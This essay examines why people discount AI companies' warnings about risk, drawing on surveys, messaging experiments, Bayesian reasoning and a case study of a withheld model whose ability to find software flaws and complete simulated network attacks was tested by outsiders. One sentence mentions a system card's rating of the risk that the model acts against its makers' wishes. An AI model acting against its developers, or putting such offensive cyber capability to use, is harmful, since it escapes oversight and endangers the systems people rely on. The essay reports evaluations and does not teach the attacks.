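Before reading any arguments about safety, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Smaller shares thought that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own (37%) and that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves (35%). But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which means that many who thought the risks were overstated did not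 dismiss them.

None of the nine statements was about companies' motives, so the survey can't show how many specialists distrust the industry. The omission is weak evidence that experts didn't often bring up the industry's interests, because Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 interviews with AI experts and turned the nine leading ones into statements. But the interviews took place in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI companies widely known, and the experts were responding to standard arguments about the danger, not to anything a company had reported.

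On average, specialists working in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated (3.57 compared with 3.27 on a five-point scale). Only about 18 of these industry specialists took part, so the difference may be due to chance. The result doesn't suggest that working in the industry makes people talk up the danger, although the engineers surveyed may think differently from the executives who give interviews.

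The least concerned specialists also knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. They may have dismissed the risk because they had not encountered the arguments for it, or they may never have read the arguments because they thought the subject silly. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and many of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship programme, so the percentages are a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe.

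### Experiments that change the message

Hanna and Bender, among others, have charged that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi examined this charge in survey experiments published in 2025. People who read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the claim that such talk distracts the public, but it doesn't show whether governments are distracted, which was the critics' main worry.

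It also suggests that warnings of extinction do not usually provoke a backlash, since they raised concern on average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger shift among 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

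The audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried, and there was no comparison group, so this provides little evidence about sceptics. Longstanding critics of the AI companies wrote the book, so listeners didn't need to trust the industry to believe them.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people to see which would mobilise the public. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers they can relate to their own lives.

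These are further possible reasons for dismissing AI risk that don't involve distrust of the industry. But the message test compared themes and was not designed to show which of these reasons was responsible. A message can also fail to mobilise people who believe it. Someone may accept that AI could end humanity but see no point in signing a petition, while a parent may act at once on a smaller danger to a child. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. Several of these researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, so they were interested in finding messages that work.

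*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) also varied the content. Four groups read about either chatbots or recommendation systems, in language that did or did not treat the systems as people. A fifth group read articles about severe, large-scale risks. Participants gave their views before and after reading, so the study can measure changes in opinion. But the design can't show whether the same articles would have been less convincing coming from an AI company.

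### Experiments that change the messenger

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps the environment, to read that it harms the environment, or to read nothing. The information came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

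People who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. Bad news lowered ratings by about 28 points when it came from a scientist and about 30 when it came from a news outlet. Good news from either source raised them by about 20 points. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, but the source made a clear difference to only one, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. With so many comparisons, this difference could easily be chance.

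People may still care who reports a danger from AI. Neither messenger had anything obvious to gain, and the news outlet was passing on scientists' findings, so readers had little reason to treat the two differently. The bad news was about energy use, which is easier to accept than a claim that a model has deceived its testers. Using a company that sells AI as the messenger would have been a much more demanding test, especially if it reported that its own product was harmful.

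The experiment found that people who read about AI's environmental harms also became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity, by about 10 points. Bad news about the technology made them more worried in general, whereas critics of AI scepticism fear that it makes people more dismissive.

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) found larger effects of the source, but for warnings about false news rather than AI risk. Horne showed 2,049 people false news with warning labels attributed to a social media platform, its users, fact checkers or an AI system. Every label reduced trust in the false information, and the AI label was modestly more effective than the rest. Its advantage appeared among people who distrusted news organisations, but not among those who trusted them highly.

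If the same pattern holds for AI risk, people who distrust AI companies might respond much better to an independent warning than to one from a company, while people who trust the companies would respond similarly to both. Average results, like those on AI's environmental effects, could then hide differences between the two groups.

The drug-trial studies attributed the same finding to a company for some readers and to an independent body for others, then asked how much they believed it. No published experiment seems to have done this for AI risk. In the AI experiments, either the source stayed the same or neither source was a company with something to sell. Some also measured worry or willingness to act, which can rise even when belief in a company's report falls.

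## Tell the explanations apart in a real case

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest substitute is a real company warning that outsiders soon tested. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. People took sides immediately, and independent results arrived about a week later, so we can ask who should have changed their mind and by how much.

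### The announcement and Altman's reply

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announcement (7 April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It forecast that such abilities would soon spread, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It also set out Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the general public and offer it to more than 50 organisations that build or maintain important software.

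According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document about the model's testing, the company held the model back largely because of its cybersecurity skills, although its formal safety policy did not require this. Because Anthropic had a choice, a reader could suspect that publicity played a part.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the warning "fear-based marketing" in *The Great Reset at OpenAI*, an episode of the Core Memory podcast. That phrase describes Anthropic's motive but doesn't settle what the model can do. Altman also had an obvious reason to play down a competitor's product, so his remark deserves some skepticism too.

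A few weeks later OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a less restricted version of its own model, only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cited a source who said the model was roughly as capable as Mythos. OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with it having concluded that the danger was real, but also with it having noticed that exclusivity helps sell a product.

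The software developer Simon Willison shared Altman's suspicion but checked it against evidence that Anthropic did not control. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. One of Anthropic's examples was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Willison found the published repair, dated 25 March, and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of other widely used software who had recently begun receiving many good AI-written security reports. This evidence did not prove that Mythos had found the flaw by itself, but it was enough for Willison to think the caution was justified.

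### What the outside tests confirmed

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and published its results by 14 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

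In May the AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten.

These results support a narrower claim than the one Anthropic made. The simulated networks were small and had no one defending them, the testers had already given the model access, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI said it could not be sure the model could attack a well-defended system. AISI also did not check the count of thousands of flaws, and no laboratory test could confirm the forecast of severe consequences for economies and national security.

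In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had backed up Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at identifying flaws. That goes a little too far, because finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills, and the evidence for each differs. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploiting flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

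Epoch AI was less sure that the model was a large advance in finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded far more serious flaws than usual that spring, and in May the number was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had promised its partners and other participants up to $100 million of free use, and anyone who suddenly spends that much on searching will find more flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

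Some sceptics also had a good point when they said that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that this was nearly true of an early version, which outsiders had used for some of the tests. The version that Anthropic's partners received was stronger, and Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. Some of its evidence came from Anthropic and its partners, so the review is not wholly independent, but the part based on AISI's tests is more independent than the rest.

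### How far a sceptic should have moved

Before the announcement, a sceptic might have thought there was a 20% chance Mythos could take over a small, weakly defended network unaided, and a 75% chance Anthropic was hyping. With the invented probabilities from the earlier worked example, the announcement should have raised her 20% to only about 25%. She could fairly have said on 7 April that she didn't believe Mythos could do this.

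To allow for mistakes, suppose AISI would report a complete takeover with probability 0.9 if the model had this ability and 0.03 if it did not. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 30 and should have raised her belief from 25% to about 91%.

Someone else who also started at 25% and stayed there needs a reason to disregard the test. AISI depends on AI companies for early access to their models, so this person might suspect it of wanting to please them. But to end up at even 30%, they would have to think there was about a 74% chance that AISI would have confirmed the claim whatever it saw. That is hard to defend, because AISI's April report included the model's failure on the second simulation and AISI's own doubts about well-defended systems.

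Keeping the same opinion can also be correct, depending on which claim the person doubted. Suppose the sceptic thinks that a model able to take over a weakly defended network has only a one in five chance of being able to take over a well-defended one. AISI's test should then raise her belief that the model can take over a well-defended network from about 5% to about 18%, so she can still call it unlikely. A critic who always accepted that the model was good at this, but doubted that releasing it would cause a disaster, learned almost nothing relevant from the test.

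### What each explanation predicts

A single dismissal fits several explanations equally well (the identification problem), so we can tell them apart only by how the person responds when something changes. For each explanation on the left, the table shows what to expect from a person who has dismissed a company's warning if that explanation is right.

| Explanation | An independent source reports the same result | The company's past alarms prove accurate | The warning costs the company money | The company issues reassurance |
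|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted discount | Belief rises | Trust in the next warning rises | Belief rises if the cost is real | Belief depends on what the company gains by reassuring |
| Rejection of the source itself | Belief rises | Little change | Little change | Disbelieves this too |
| Guilt by association | The independent source loses credibility | Little change | Little change | People who repeat the reassurance lose credibility |
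| Hype backlash or cry-wolf effect | Belief rises unless distrust has spread to the new source | Trust rises if the person hears about it | Little change | Doubts it if it resembles earlier hype |
| Naive cynicism | Belief rises if the new source has no obvious motive | Small rise in trust | Belief rises if no other motive comes to mind | Suspects a motive here too |
| Motivated cynicism | Suspects the new source if that is convenient | Little change | Finds another motive | Drops the suspicion if the news is convenient |
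| Motivated reasoning or solution aversion | Finds a new objection | Little change | Little change | Believes it readily |
| High acceptance threshold | Belief rises, perhaps not far enough | Small rise in trust | Small rise | Demands equally strong evidence |

These are tendencies, and a person may have two of them at once. Some of their predictions are also hard to tell apart in practice. Someone who reasonably discounts a company's claims and someone who rejects them outright may both accept AISI's result, so that test can't show whether the earlier disbelief was excessive. The Mythos case includes something relevant to every column, though some of it is less clear.

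AISI's evaluation is the independent source. A reader who accepted the narrower claim after 14 April was probably reacting to Anthropic's vested interest, as he had said. If he instead decided that AISI must be part of the industry only because it agreed with Anthropic, his behavior fits guilt by association.

The same results are also evidence about Anthropic's record. GPT-2 is a weak precedent for Mythos, but Mythos is a better one for the next model because outsiders tested Mythos while the argument was still going on. A single accurate alarm should still improve a sceptic's trust less than one might expect. In the example, the announcement should raise the chance that Anthropic was hyping from 75% to about 92%, and AISI's confirmation should then lower it to about 77%. A company that hypes everything will sometimes be right, so the sceptic needs to see a run of accurate alarms with few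 false ones.

The cost to Anthropic is the least clear of the four. The company gave up general sales of its best model and donated $4 million to groups that maintain free software. But the $100 million was a limit on free use, which costs a company less than its list price. It also worked much like a free sample, since Anthropic planned to charge participants for the model afterwards. In October the company widened its programme for selling such models to security professionals. In April it had said it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, so the later sales don't show that the warning was insincere.

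In June the American government restricted Anthropic's models. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) describes export controls that stopped the company from letting foreign nationals use them, and notes that OpenAI was meanwhile able to release an update to its own cyber model. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5, a successor to the April model, and two weeks later allowed roughly 100 companies and federal agencies to use it. The restrictions look expensive for Anthropic, but nobody has shown that the April warning caused them, so a sceptic would be right to question a claim that the warning lost Anthropic its foreign customers.

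Anthropic also concluded in the system card that "catastrophic risks remain low", including the risks from chemical and biological weapons and from the model acting against its makers' wishes, although it rated the last of these higher than for earlier models. Someone who calls the cybersecurity warning marketing but quotes this conclusion as proof that AI is safe has accepted the company's word when it was welcome. Like the retired copywriter, this person could have a consistent reason for believing the reassurance, but would have to explain why a company that sells by frightening people warned about one danger and played down the others.

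### Careful doubt and blanket disbelief

One case cannot show how a person treats evidence in general. We need to see how they judge many findings, some sound and some unsound. Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate two qualities here. *Discrimination* is how well the person tells sound findings from unsound ones. The *acceptance threshold* is how much evidence they demand before accepting any claim.

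Both come from two percentages, the share of sound findings the person accepts and the share of unsound ones:

Discrimination = z(sound accepted) − z(unsound accepted)

Threshold = −½ × [z(sound accepted) + z(unsound accepted)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For 80% it is 0.84, and for 20% it is −0.84. A threshold of zero is neutral, and a positive one means the person is hard to convince. These are three invented readers:

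| Reader | Sound findings accepted | Unsound findings accepted | Discrimination | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Strict | 30% | 3% | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| Blanket disbeliever | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.64 |

The strict reader can tell sound findings from unsound ones nearly as well as the careful reader can. If she kept that ability and relaxed her threshold to zero, she would accept about 75% of sound findings and 25% of unsound ones. She differs from the careful reader mainly in how much evidence she demands. Because she rejects most sound findings, an observer might easily mistake her for a blanket disbeliever, who can't tell the two kinds of finding apart or doesn't try.

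Whether strictness is a mistake depends on how many findings are unsound. Suppose all three readers judge 120 findings. If half are sound, the careful reader makes 24 errors and the strict reader about 44. If only 20 are sound, the careful reader still makes 24 errors, rejecting four sound findings and accepting 20 unsound ones, while the strict reader makes 17. The strict reader therefore makes fewer errors in a field full of hype. But 14 of her 17 errors are rejections of sound findings, and if those findings concern real dangers, rejecting them may matter much more than believing a few false alarms.

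Research on misinformation shows why the two measures should be kept separate. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games meant to teach people to recognise misinformation. When the true and false items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true from false. Someone who looked only at the ratings of false items would have thought the games worked. An article that teaches readers to recognise AI hype could have the same effect, and its author would probably count the extra disbelief as a success.

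Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used a fuller version of the method. It traces how people's answers change across a range of thresholds, so it relies less on a single pair of percentages. To apply either version to AI, researchers would need risk findings that outsiders had later confirmed or refuted, which would exclude findings still in dispute.

They could also calculate a separate threshold for each kind of report. A person whose threshold is high for every kind of report is strict. Someone whose threshold is high for company reports but neutral for university reports distrusts companies, perhaps rightly. If the threshold is high for alarming findings and low for comforting ones, regardless of who reports them, motivated reasoning becomes a more likely explanation, though the person may have had good reason to expect comforting results.

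### An experiment that could decide the matter

An experiment can control what the Mythos case left to chance. Participants would read about an invented company's model and a test of whether it can break into networks. The researchers would assign four things at random:

- The source is either the company or a university with no ties to it.
- The source gains either from alarm, for example by selling security services, or from reassurance, for example because customers would leave a dangerous product.
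- The evidence is either a single unrepeated test or a large test with published records.
- The test finds either that the model can break in or that it can't.

This makes 16 versions. Each participant would read one version and give two estimates of the chance that the model has the ability, one before reading and one after. The first estimate lets researchers distinguish an earlier doubt about the danger from a wish that it weren't real.

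Varying the source's incentive separates two explanations that most earlier experiments did not distinguish. A careful reader should discount alarming results more when the source gains from alarm, and reassuring results more when it gains from reassurance. A motivated reader who hopes the model is safe will discount the alarming results in both conditions. To make sure the hope comes before the discounting, researchers could also threaten some randomly chosen participants with the loss of a favourite chatbot, as suggested earlier.

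Varying the strength of the evidence does not settle whether a reader is biased. A biased reader might ignore how good a company's test is, but a sound reader who suspects the company will also give the test's quality less weight, because evidence from a doubtful source can move belief only so far. To detect over-discounting, the researchers need to know what each participant's own assumptions imply. They could ask for the two probabilities that make up the likelihood ratio and calculate what the participant's final belief should have been, much as Critcher and Dunning did for judgements of motives. A participant whose belief falls well below that figure has over-discounted by his own standards, though one whose belief matches it may still, like the copywriter, have too low an opinion of the company. Half the participants should answer these questions only at the end, in case they make people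 more careful.

Such an experiment has to be large. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false positive. These correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 on the bell curve. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, the number of people in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 390

If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, this is a difference of five points, about what the studies of doctors suggested. The Dutch trial with psychiatrists had 395 people, roughly half as many as it would have needed to detect a difference of that size.

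The more interesting questions concern interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, naming the company might lower belief by 0.3 standard deviations when the news is alarming and by 0.2 when it is reassuring. To detect that gap of 0.1, each of the four combinations needs:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 3,100

Halving the size of the effect quadruples the number of people needed, and comparing four averages instead of two doubles it again, to about 12,500. The 16 versions don't increase this total, because each combination of two factors draws on four versions, so about 780 people per version would be enough. If the estimates taken beforehand correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for them roughly halves the total, to about 6,400.

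An online survey could reach that sample size, but it is far larger than the sample in any of the experiments on funding and conflicts of interest described earlier. A small study that finds no interaction would therefore be only weak evidence that none exists.

### How the diagnosis goes wrong

The most common mistake is to explain why someone is wrong before showing that they are wrong. C. S. Lewis named this *Bulverism* in the 1940s, after an imaginary man called Ezekiel Bulver. As a boy, Bulver hears his father make an argument about triangles and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that there is no need to refute an opponent's argument.

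Altman's phrase "fear-based marketing" is Bulverism if he meant it as a reason to think the model harmless. Telling a sceptic that she suffers from hype backlash is also Bulverism if nobody has checked whether her doubts were excessive. A belief of 25% might have been exactly right on 7 April, before AISI had published anything.

Refuting a claim about companies' motives does not show that the danger is real either. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* calls the usual explanations for why AI companies warn of danger "clearly false", partly because experts outside the companies are just as worried. For example, it cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. This is the right kind of evidence against the idea that companies invented the worry. But "clearly false" is too strong, since a company can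 profit from a fear it did not invent. And researchers' opinions are some evidence of danger, but much weaker evidence than a test would be.

People also tend to test only their opponents. Believers in AI risk who ask whether sceptics changed their minds after AISI's report should also ask what their own reaction would have been if Mythos had failed both simulations. If they would have called the tests too crude, they are as immovable as the person who stayed at 25%. The same applies to someone who shared AISI's 73% figure widely but never mentioned its doubts about well-defended systems. Each row of the table applies equally well to a person who accepts every warning, with reassurance and alarm swapped.

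The choice of case can also bias the result. Outsiders confirmed much of what the company reported about Mythos, so the people who doubted those reports look worse than they would in a fair sample. A case where testing refuted the warning would instead make the people who believed it look gullible. A fair comparison would list warnings before anyone tests them, record what people think of each one, and wait for the results.
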